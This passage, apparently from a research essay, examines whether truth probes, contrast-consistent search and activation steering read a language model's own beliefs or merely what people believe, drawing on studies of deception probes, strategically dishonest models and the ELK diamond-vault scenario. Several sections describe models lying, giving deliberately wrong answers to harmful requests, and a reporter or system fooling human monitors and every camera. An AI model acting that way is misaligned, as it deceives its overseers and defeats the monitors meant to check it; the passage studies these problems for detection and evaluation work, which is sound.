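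To measure the effect, Marks and Tegmark took the probability that the model calls a statement true minus the probability that it calls it false. Write D⁻ for the average of this difference over false statements, D⁺ for the average over true statements, and D* for the average over false statements after steering. The normalised indirect effect is

(D* − D⁻)/(D⁺ − D⁻)

If the averages are −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.1 for false ones after steering, the effect is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. An effect of 1 means the model now treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. The researcher couldn't compute the effect for the letters, because doing so requires knowing which statements are false.

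### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

A small invented example shows how reading and steering can favour different directions. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is higher for true statements and also for formal ones, while the second depends only on formality:

| Statement | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | 4 | 3 | 1 |
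| True, informal | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| False, formal | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| False, informal | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Subtracting the second number from the first separates true statements from false ones perfectly, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But true statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along (1, 0). Turning the false formal statement into the true formal one requires adding 2 to the first number and leaving the second alone, as the mean difference does. Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which produces a combination that isn't in the table. The second number helps the probe by cancelling out formality, which is no reason to change it when steering.

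Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes. If m is the mean difference and Σ is a table of how the activations vary among statements with the same label, each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they can vary. In the example, this gives (9 + λ, −9). With λ near 0 the direction is almost (1, −1), at λ = 9 it is proportional to (2, −1), and with a very large λ it is almost (1, 0).

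They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself on two concepts, truthfulness and whether a review is positive. In all three models and for both concepts, the best steering direction was different from the best probe and always closer to the mean difference. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, whereas the mean difference had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89. In a sweep over ten layers, the best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

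For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. The table compares the effect of a direction at or near the best probe with that of the mean difference, at the same side effect:

| Model | AUROC of the best probe | Effect relative to the mean difference | Same comparison with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
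| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |

The last column comes from a control experiment, which removed an instruction that the main runs had included in the steering prompts but not in the texts the probe read. The 130 per cent for Gemma is mostly due to the mean difference, whose effect fell to about a third of its size in the main runs. Even there, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

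In the main runs on reviews, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models with matched texts.

Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The directions near the best probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so less than half of each push would have had an effect. Pushing harder didn't make up for this, because the side effect reached its limit at 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength allowed for the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's predictions from this assumption had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects across directions, although they were too low for Gemma.

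The truthfulness results depend on one dataset, TruthfulQA, which supplied both the examples for finding the directions and the questions for testing them. The measured effect is a shift in preference, which may be too small to change an answer.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a map fitted to neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. All 12 comparisons reuse the same three models, and nine were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. They are still a reason for caution when probes transfer well between two models, because the models may be less similar in what changes their answers than in what a probe can read from them.

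### Judging a text and behaving differently

Bajwa and Poesio checked whether the split between reading and steering extends beyond truth. They studied three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim. They fitted probes by logistic regression and by mean difference. Each text has many words, so they compared three ways of combining the activations, which were using only the last word's, averaging over all the words, and learning a weight for each word.

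The best choices, judged on kinds of text that the probes had not been fitted to, were:

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction | Layer for detection | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged words | 0.722 | Mean difference, averaged words | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged words | 0.774 | Mean difference, averaged words | 20 | 6–10 |
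| Sycophancy | Mean difference, last word | 0.879 | Logistic regression, learned weights | 19 | 6–10 |

The pattern for deception and high stakes matches the earlier work, but the pattern for sycophancy is the reverse. The sycophancy replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging over all the words diluted the signal, which may explain the reversal. A last-word direction might have done better, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with one.

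They measured the steering effect in two ways. First they showed the model a transcript, steered it while it read, and asked whether the assistant in the transcript had shown the behaviour. They scored the answers with the same formula as Marks and Tegmark. Then they let the steered model write its own replies, which another language model rated from 1 to 10.

The two measures often disagreed. On new high-stakes conversations, the strongest push along the mean difference had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes texts, but the rating of its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, the ratings hardly moved on either new dataset. On new sycophancy questions, one push along the mean difference made the model less inclined to call a transcript sycophantic, while the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from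 about 1 to 9.42. Those replies also became much less coherent.

Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the rating model against human judges. Still, the results suggest that the researcher should choose which outcome to measure before steering. Steering that makes the model call "One person wrote both letters" true may leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged, so she might see no difference when she asks it to write a biography of the scribe.

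### Steering towards "unknown"

One obvious use of steering would be to make a model admit that it doesn't know who wrote the letters. Sadeghi and Becker tried something similar on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Each model gave one main answer and five more sampled at random, and could say "I don't know". If the main answer was wrong and none of the five samples was correct, they called the error uncertain if at most two samples repeated it and confident if at least four did.

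They then steered along the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table gives the rise in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

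Pushes in random directions with the same side effect did much less, so the direction mattered. However, the models had already answered "I don't know" to most of the questions used to represent "unknown". The direction may therefore represent the tendency to abstain rather than an internal record of missing knowledge.

Steering also did little to bring out correct answers. When the main answer was wrong but at least one of the five samples was right, steering corrected the answer 11 per cent of the time in Llama and 3 per cent in each of the other two models. A random direction did so 6 per cent of the time in Llama and 6 and 9 per cent in the other two. These figures are rough because there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model.

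If the model had learned a common scholarly mistake about the letters, it would probably repeat the mistake confidently. Steering towards "unknown" would then be unlikely to change the answer, and the researcher might wrongly take that stability as a sign of knowledge.

### Moving a premise

Steering can also test whether the model draws conclusions from what a probe reads. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) examines how a premise changes the probe's score for a related statement. For example, the model reads "December is during the winter for New York" before "In New York, days are shortest in December".

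Relevant premises shifted scores as expected, raising them for statements that followed from the premise and lowering them for statements that contradicted it. But irrelevant text also had a large influence. On school science questions with Llama-2-7b, an unrelated or scrambled premise moved the score by roughly 70 to 120 per cent as much as the relevant one did for probes fitted without premises, and by roughly 40 to 70 per cent as much for probes fitted with them.

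Next, Schouten and colleagues steered Llama-2-13b while it read the premise, pushing the activations away from "true", and recorded the probe's score for the later statement. Scores for statements that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and scores for statements that contradicted it rose. Steering that lowered every later score could not have produced both changes. They conclude that these directions causally affect how the model takes context into account. Directions from logistic regression again had a smaller effect than the mean difference.

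The experiment uses the same direction to steer the model and to measure the outcome, so it doesn't independently check what the direction represents. A direction that represented "this text treats the claim as accepted" should give the same result, since accepting a premise usually means accepting what follows from it.

For the letters, the premise could be "Both letters use the same rare abbreviation". If steering this premise towards "false" lowered the probe's score for common authorship and raised its score for separate authorship, the researcher would have some evidence that the model's judgement depends on the clue. But she would have to compare this result with the effect of steering an irrelevant sentence, because such sentences strongly affected these probes.

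### A perfect readout with little effect

In Jayabahu's game, a model reveals a secret bit to allies and lies about it to rivals. He steered along the directions of two probes from this game. One probe, fitted on trials with allies and trials with rivals, had decoded the bit perfectly on new rival trials. In the Gemma model trained with rewards to lie, steering along this probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

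That null result has limits. The model was lying on every trial beforehand, so a push that made lying more likely would not have shown up. The same kind of direction had some effect on other models. With the Gemma model that a prompt told to deceive rivals, Jayabahu looked at the 504 rival trials in which the bit was 1. He compared a negative and a positive push of the same size:

| Direction | Truthful answers, negative push | Truthful answers, positive push |
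|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on both kinds of trial | 185 | 264 |
| Probe fitted on ally trials only | 81 | 432 |

The ally-fitted probe read the bit less accurately on these trials, but steering with it had a much stronger effect on the answer. A researcher who chose between the two probes by steering effect would have picked the one that misrepresented the truth when the model lied.

"Truthful" is also a misleading way to describe the change. The push was the same on every trial, so it could have made the model favour the answer "1" without affecting how it represents the secret. At an earlier layer, strong pushes along either direction had this result:

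| Push | Truthful answers when the bit was 1 | Truthful answers when the bit was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100% | 0% |
| Negative | 0% | 100% |

The model gave the same answer on every trial, whatever the secret bit was. If Jayabahu had looked only at the trials in which the secret bit was 1, a positive push would have appeared to make the model perfectly honest. He points out that the test can't distinguish a bias towards one answer from a change in the model's representation of the secret bit.

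The effect of steering also depended on the layer. At layers 8 and 16, the two probes had nearly the same direction and similar effects. They differed at layers 24 and 32, where the ally-fitted direction had a stronger effect. At layer 40, neither had much effect.

Jayabahu also tried removing the perfect probe's direction from the activations. The model's behaviour didn't change, but a newly fitted probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so removing the direction hadn't removed the bit. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model uses it. When he replaced all the activations at the answer position with those from another trial, the answers flipped every time. The model must use something at that position, but replacing all the activations doesn't show which part.

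### Four checks on one deception probe

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published case for agreement among different methods in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. They studied models that answer harmful requests in ways that look helpful but are deliberately wrong. To detect this, they fitted probes to activations recorded while a model stated the same true fact after being told to be honest or dishonest. They call the probes reliable based on four checks.

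First, they used mathematics problems rewritten to be about harmful subjects, so the correct answers were still known. A system prompt told the model to answer harmful questions dishonestly. They counted a wrong answer as dishonest if the model had solved the harmless version of the same problem.

Second, they compared the probe with GPT-5 and a smaller model, which read each answer together with the model's written reasoning and judged whether it was deceptive. They scored every method by F1, which combines the share of dishonest answers it catches with the share of its accusations that are right. These are the results for six of the eight models:

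| Model | Probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-14B | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 0.0 |

Third, they steered QwQ-32B along the probe's direction. On the mathematics problems, steering could lower the share of dishonest answers to 5 per cent or raise it to 96 per cent. When the model had to choose explicitly between honesty, refusal and compliance, steering lowered how often it chose dishonesty by 22 per cent or raised it by 27 per cent.

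Finally, they trained QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful mathematics problems without being prompted to. The trained model often treated these problems as ordinary mathematics and answered correctly. The probe still distinguished the correct answers from the dishonest ones.

These results are impressive, especially for a probe fitted to simple facts. A probe that had only learned to recognise the wording of its training prompts would have had little chance of passing all four checks. But the checks overlap:

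| Check | What it adds | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Known mathematical answers | Labels from outside the model | Supplies the problems for the other three checks |
| GPT-5 as a monitor | A method that doesn't use activations | Reads the same reasoning that the probe reads |
| Steering | Evidence of a causal effect | Uses the probe's direction and counts the same wrong answers |
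| Dishonesty without a prompt | Removes the instruction to deceive | Uses the same probe and the same kind of problem |

The known answers are the most independent part of the evidence, because arithmetic doesn't depend on either detector. But they only show that an answer is wrong, not that the model intended it to be. A smaller model may have solved the harmless version by luck and then made an honest mistake, which could help explain why the probe and GPT-5 both scored badly on the smaller models. The published probe scores also come from the best-performing layer, which can't be identified without labels.

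The probe's agreement with GPT-5 is less independent than it looks, because the probe averages its scores over the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. If that reasoning contains a plan to give a wrong answer, GPT-5 can read it and the probe can detect it in the activations. Panfilov and colleagues think GPT-5 did well because the models wrote down their intentions. They report that their probes failed completely on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect what they were doing. A monitor that relies on the reasoning would presumably fail on those models too.

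Steering shows that the probe's direction affects whether the model answers dishonestly. But when a prompt asks for dishonest answers, the model follows the instruction by being dishonest, so a direction for obeying that instruction could also pass the test. The check on the trained model is valuable because it removes the instruction. However, that model lied when it treated a problem as harmful and told the truth when it treated it as ordinary mathematics, so a probe that tracked whether the model treated the problem as harmful would separate the answers equally well.

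The four checks therefore provide more support than one would, but much less than four unrelated experiments would. They also depend on mathematics problems with known answers, which the historians don't have.

### What a mismatch refutes

Suppose the researcher steers along her probe's direction and the model's answers about the letters don't change. This refutes the claim that adding the direction, at those layers and strengths, controls the answers. The activations could still contain the model's judgement, since a probe can read a signal accurately from activation values that have no effect on the answer. The judgement could also still affect the answers along another direction or at another layer.

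She would learn little from a steering result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that steering along a probe's direction visibly changes the answers 60 per cent of the time if the probe tracks the model's judgement, and 20 per cent of the time if it tracks something incidental. If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, seeing the answers change raises the probability that her probe tracks the judgement to 75 per cent, and seeing no change lowers it to 33 per cent. If the alternative is instead that the probe tracks the archivist's opinion, which could easily influence the answers just as much, neither result changes her estimate.

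A poor probe can also steer well, so a strong steering effect does not guarantee an accurate readout. As Jayabahu's two probes show, discarding the more accurate probe because the other steers better would be a mistake.

Before drawing conclusions from a failure, she should steer along the mean difference as well as her probe's weights, try several layers, and compare the results with pushes in random directions. If the mean difference works where the weights failed, the property her training labels picked out probably does influence the model's answers. But both directions come from the same labelled facts, so steering with either one can't show whether that property is truth or what informed people believe.

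## Features that would pass every comparison

Labels, contrast pairs and steering all failed to rule out one rival to the truth: what informed people believe.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that nobody fully understands. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that end with the diamond in its place. But a plan could also produce that video by swapping the diamond for a fake or by tampering with the camera. The predictor could hardly get the video right without taking the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" about the tampering.

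The obvious remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal computations. People can supply training answers only for plans simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters would give those answers:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into human terms.
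- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If people label every training question correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well in training. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

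Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these mistakes aside, because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

They also consider getting labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person could tamper with the camera herself and label the result correctly, even if it fools everyone watching. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but one that simulates the best-informed person could still pass, even though it would miss any tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. Similarly, the researcher could test her methods on medieval documents forged by a colleague. That might expose a probe that tracks the opinion of casual readers, but not one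 that tracks what the best expert on old handwriting would conclude.

### Three methods that go wrong together

Suppose the researcher has 900 questions about manuscripts that scholars can check, and they get all of them right. She also has the hundred disputed letters. If pressed, scholars would lean towards the right answer on 80 of these and the wrong one on 20, though nobody knows which. Her probe, CCS and the model's own answers all track scholarly opinion perfectly. The table compares this with three methods that track the truth:

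| | All track the truth | All track scholarly opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 checkable questions | 900 | 900 |
| Agreement on the 900 checkable questions | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement on the 100 letters | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on the 100 letters | 100 | 80 |

The two cases differ only in how many letters the methods get right, which she can't observe.

Scholars would conclude that one of the 20 letters they would get wrong has the same author as its companion, because both contain a rare abbreviation. The spelling points to two writers, and the model has detected this. The supervised probe still returns "yes", because its training labels never separated opinion from truth. CCS gives 0.95 to the "yes" half of the contrast pair and 0.05 to the "no" half, so its consistency loss is 0 and its confidence loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. A CCS probe that tracked the truth would give 0.05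 and 0.95, with the same loss. The model has learned to continue human text, so it also answers "yes". If it bases that answer on what scholars would say, steering along the probe's direction will change the answer too.

### Why more consistency conditions don't exclude a simulated person

CCS only requires consistency under negation, and a stricter method could add rules for "and" and "or". But these rules only restrict how answers fit together. Let A be "One person wrote both letters" and B be "Both letters come from the same monastery". Logic allows four sets of answers:

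| A | B | Not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False | False |

Every row obeys all the rules, but only one matches the facts. With n logically unrelated statements there are 2ⁿ such rows, or 1,024 for ten statements. A scholar who believes both A and B has the beliefs in the first row. A probe that tracked her beliefs would pass every logical test, even if A and B were both false. Likewise, if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, no test built on those laws can distinguish them from the model's.

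*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* predicts that extra conditions in future methods will remove trivial distractions such as "Banana", but not the beliefs of people whom a model can simulate. The paper's experiments with Alice fit this prediction, although the probes may only have detected matching words.

Real people contradict themselves, so a researcher could look for the most consistent candidate, assuming that a model's own beliefs contain fewer contradictions than its picture of somebody else's. That might exclude a muddled character, but it would not exclude a careful expert who is wrong, and the model's own beliefs may also contain contradictions.

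Christiano and colleagues discuss a more demanding check that compares answers across situations. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only where people could see it, which would look suspicious. However, a reporter could also learn to give whatever answers look consistent under the checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they say this argument is far from conclusive. If people compared enough randomly chosen situations, keeping up a false but consistent story might take more computation than answering honestly.

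Another idea is to favour reporters whose answers depend heavily on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a reporter that works out how probable a person would consider each answer, then chooses one using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If scholars would put the chance of common authorship at 70 per cent, this reporter would answer "yes" about 70 per cent of the time. Its answers would vary with the internal state but convey nothing about the model's judgement. Comparing methods could expose this particular trick, because two such reporters that drew their random numbers independently would agree on only 58 per cent of questions like this one.

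### How many truth-like features there are

Collin Burns, lead author of the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that rivals of this kind would be few enough to deal with one by one. He reasoned that when a model reads an ordinary question, it might usefully represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think it true. Representing whether Bill Gates would think it true would be of little use unless the prompt mentioned him. Burns therefore proposed finding every feature that satisfies the consistency conditions and then picking out the model's own belief. He imagined that two to eight candidates would remain, and thought even 1,024 would probably not be much worse.

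Farquhar and his co-authors disagree about the number of such features. They argue that a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing various superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Huben (2022) raised a similar objection in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, arguing that GPT models are very good at role-play, so they should capture much of the diversity of human viewpoints.

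The two sides are partly counting different things. A model may be able to represent thousands of viewpoints when prompted to, yet compute only a few while reading a plain question. Burns's proposal requires only that the model compute few viewpoints on a plain question, whereas the argument from role-play mainly shows that it can represent many when prompted.

Geometry alone doesn't keep the number of such features low. Suppose a model stored each of 300 facts in its own activation value, as 1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. A linear probe could give each value either a positive or a negative weight and still assign opposite scores to every statement and its negation. That allows 2³⁰⁰ probes, or about 10⁹⁰. Real models are unlikely to store facts so separately, and most of these probes would match nobody's beliefs, so the features they read wouldn't be useful to a model. But a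 model could plausibly store ten groups of facts separately, such as those that only one political party accepts, and that would still allow 1,024 combinations of positive and negative weights.

The experimental evidence sets a minimum on the number of truth-like features, but none of the experiments counts those that a model computes while reading a plain question. Fabien Roger's twenty rounds of CCS found many accurate directions, but these could all be versions of one feature. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* is more informative. It reports nearly perpendicular directions for truth and for the beliefs of an era, which suggests that at least one group's beliefs leave their own trace in the activations. It also reports that training on a character's answers barely moved the truth probe. This is mildly encouraging for Burns, because it means that a simulated belief needn't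 replace the feature that a truth probe reads.

Even a short list would be hard to compile. Burns suggested searching for features one at a time, requiring each new one to be uncorrelated with those already found. In the example with 1,000 questions, truth and scholarly opinion match on 980. A search that had already found scholarly opinion would reject truth as too similar, unless the researcher ran it on questions where the two often differ.

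The next step is to choose from the list. Ten yes-no questions would be enough to pick one of 1,024 candidates if each question halved the list. But we have no labels for the questions that separate the model's belief from expert opinion. Burns's solution was to use questions on which people have no opinion. A simulated person's belief should then be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident if it knows the answer. This is a sensible test, but current probes may not be good enough for it. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave fairly confident scores even to statements of political values. A simulated person with strong views on an obscure subject, such as medieval scribes, would also pass the test.

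Instead of choosing one candidate, the researcher could also accept "yes" only when every candidate on the list gives "yes". If the model's own belief is on the list, the model must then believe the answer. Agreement is useful evidence here because the candidates are known to differ on other questions. However, a single candidate that represents a simulated crank's beliefs could block a correct answer, and she cannot confirm that the list is complete.

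### The worst case and the ordinary case

Christiano and colleagues judge training methods by a strict standard. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible situation in which it would fail. A single convincing failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the situation. They chose this standard because they fear a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. Christiano put the chance that some method can meet the standard at perhaps 50 per cent.

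Agreement between methods can't be evidence against the human simulator, because in that case the methods all track human belief and agree even when that belief is wrong. Adding a fourth method wouldn't help, because it could track human belief too.

For a particular existing model, a researcher can ask instead how likely the rival is. As in the earlier calculation with three explanations, agreement doesn't help her choose between the truth and human belief. She needs other evidence, and some of it favours the rival. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complex reporters, since simulating a person requires a whole model of human reasoning. But a language model has already learned to predict what people write, so even a simple linear probe may be able to read a simulated opinion from the activations. Burns himself guessed that the language models of 2022 represented roughly what a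 human would say is true and nothing beyond that, in which case the methods could find only human belief.

Wen and colleagues' test with blog posts counts against the rival. The model trained on ICM's labels did much better than the human annotators, so it can't simply have been reproducing the answers they would have given. It could have been simulating a more perceptive reader, but once that reader is nearly always right, the difference between its answers and the truth stops mattering in practice.

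How much the rival matters also depends on how often people are wrong. Let q be the probability that the methods track scholarly opinion, and 1 − q the probability that they track the model's own beliefs. If scholars are wrong about a share e of the letters and the model is wrong about a share m, the expected share of wrong answers is

qe + (1 − q)m

If q is 0.5, e is 0.2 and m is 0.1, this is 15 per cent. Historians might accept that for a first sorting of the archive.

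The same figures would not reassure the owner of the diamond. The letters weren't chosen to deceive anyone, so the average error rate is a fair guide to them. But the vault's system searches through many plans for one that looks good, and a plan that fools people can look as good as one that works. Even if only one plan in a thousand would fool people, a thorough search could find and choose it. The average error rate on ordinary plans would then be a poor guide to the plan the system carries out.

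A model motivated to mislead could cause a similar problem. It might give the answer that people expect and also keep its activations close to those of a simulated person, or avoid working out the truth while reading the question. A supervised probe, CCS and the model's answers all depend on that same computation, so they could all be wrong together. Christiano and colleagues discuss the equivalent remedy for the vault, installing many cameras that watch one another. They think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every camera at once.

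## Comparisons in which agreement could have failed

The researcher with the letters needs a comparison that her methods would fail if they followed the archivist's opinion. Psychologists have needed such comparisons for about a century. In 1937, one of them used an activity wheel to measure hunger and thirst in rats. The hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as two rounds of hunger scores from the same wheel (0.83). Hunger and thirst are different drives, so the wheel was probably also measuring something else, such as how active each rat was.

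Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, collected many such cases and drew two requirements from them. Different measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should not agree too closely with measures of other things (discriminant validity). In one of their examples, a 1930s test of social intelligence failed the second requirement because its parts correlated more with parts of a test of general mental alertness than with one another.

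In their account, every measurement combines a property with a method, so two scores can match because they share the property or because they share the method. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only that a measurement is repeatable, which they call reliability. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall between the two. Noël's near-perfect match was between directions built from the same wordings, so it showed little beyond reliability.

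### A matrix for truth and opinion

To separate the two sources of agreement, Campbell and Fiske measured several properties by several methods and set out all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher could do this with two properties, the truth and the archivist's opinion. She writes 1,000 prompts about manuscripts and tosses a coin to decide whether the archivist in each prompt thinks the answer is "yes" or "no". Because of the coin, the opinion matches the true answer about half the time, whatever the true answers are. She then measures both properties in three ways:

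| Method | To measure truth | To measure the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Fit it to statements labelled true or false | Fit it to the opinions she wrote |
| CCS | End each pair with an answer to the question | End each pair with an answer to "Does the archivist think so?" |
| Behavioural answer | Ask who wrote the letters | Ask what the archivist thinks |

This gives six measures. The constructed matrix below shows how often each two of them agree, in per cent:

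| | Probe, truth | CCS, truth | Model, truth | Probe, opinion | CCS, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, truth | 82 | | | | |
| Model, truth | 74 | 74 | | | |
| Probe, opinion | 94 | 82 | 74 | | |
| CCS, opinion | 82 | 94 | 74 | 82 | |
| Model, opinion | 82 | 82 | 86 | 82 | 82 |

The three cells that compare different methods of measuring truth contain 82, 74 and 74. All three values are far above 50, so the methods converge. A researcher who had compared only her three truth measures would have made no further comparisons.

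The next six cells compare measures that differ in both property and method, such as the truth probe and the model's report of the archivist's opinion (82). Agreement should be near 50, because coin flips determined the opinions. Instead, four of the cells are 82 and two are 74. The truth measures therefore agree with the opinion measures at least as often as they agree with each other, which is enough to reject them as measures of truth.

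The cells for one method applied to both properties are higher still, at 94, 94 and 86. The extra 12 points come from the method, which makes the same mistakes whichever property it is meant to measure. The three cells for the opinion are all 82, as they should be if those measures work.

The numbers assume that every measure matches the archivist's opinion on 90 per cent of the questions, except the model's answers about the letters, which match it on 80 per cent. If the three truth measures had matched the truth at those rates instead, the first three cells would still be 82, 74 and 74, but the six cells whose measures had nothing in common would fall to 50. Only the cells that involve the opinion can differ between the two cases.

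Low correlations in those cells aren't enough by themselves. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) built such a matrix for two programs that infer a writer's psychological traits from text. Measures of different traits had low correlations, which the paper takes as a sign that neither program confuses one trait with another. But measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and two programs that produced noise would also show low correlations for both. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for a failure to converge: neither method measures the property, only one does, or the property isn't a single thing.

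### Matrices in model evaluation

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to the standard tests of language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, and checked whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept rank the models in the same order.

A shared scoring format predicted higher correlations between benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. For example, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with free-response tests of refusal. In a regression on both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When format meant only whether another language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher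 correlations.

Some benchmarks seemed to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, for example, tests for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Ranking models by their BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

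These correlations are across models, whereas the researcher compares methods on questions put to one model, so the figures don't transfer to her case. But the confounders have close counterparts there. A probe and CCS share a format when they use the same contrast pairs. Desai and colleagues also warn that they didn't correct for general ability, which raises a model's scores on many tests at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a common statistical analysis of benchmark scores was apparently a proxy for model size. For the letters, question difficulty could be the shared factor, as it may have been for CCS and PCA.

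### Reversing the speaker's opinion

A full matrix requires a second set of measures. A simpler test uses only the measures of truth and, like the matrix, doesn't need labeled questions. The researcher edits the text to change a property that the methods might be tracking instead of truth, using edits that cannot change the truth itself, and then counts how many answers change.

Suppose two methods agree on 920 of 1,000 questions (the numbers are again invented). She reverses the archivist's opinion in every prompt and changes nothing else. Both methods change their answers on the same 870 questions. Her edit can't change who wrote the medieval letters, so both methods are following the archivist's opinion. The agreement rate would hardly reveal this, because at least 790 of the 920 agreed answers switched together and therefore still agree.

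The test also sets a limit on accuracy. If a method's answer to a yes-no question changes while the truth stays the same, one of its two answers is wrong. For a method that changes its answer on a share c of the questions, accuracy averaged over the two versions is therefore at most

1 − c/2

With c = 0.87, the limit is 56.5 per cent, and she has learned this without knowing any of the correct answers. The limit can show that a method is inaccurate but not that it is accurate, because a method that never changes its answers could still be wrong about all of them.

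Some answers change whenever anyone rewords a prompt. She therefore needs a placebo edit, which replaces neutral words with synonyms and leaves the opinion as it was:

| Answers changed by reversing the opinion | Answers changed by the placebo | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 870 | 20 | The method follows the opinion |
| 25 | 20 | The opinion has little effect on the answers |
| 600 | 580 | The method is unstable under any rewording |

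The edit has to change only what it is meant to change. A probe that only detects matching words would respond if the archivist's opinion contained the word "yes", so writing the opinion as "one scribe" or "two scribes" is safer. The prompt should also state that the archivist tossed a coin, so that the model has no reason to adopt her opinion.

A larger limitation is that the test covers only rival explanations that somebody has thought of and can manipulate. Researchers can easily reverse an opinion stated in a prompt, but no edit to the prompt reverses what informed people in general believe. Campbell and Fiske saw the same limit on discriminant validity. Showing that a measure of one trait differs from measures of two others does not show that it differs from a measure of a fourth. They advised testing against similar traits. In their example, social poise is easy to distinguish from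 an interest in art, but it should also differ from leadership.

### Equally accurate probes and the same edit

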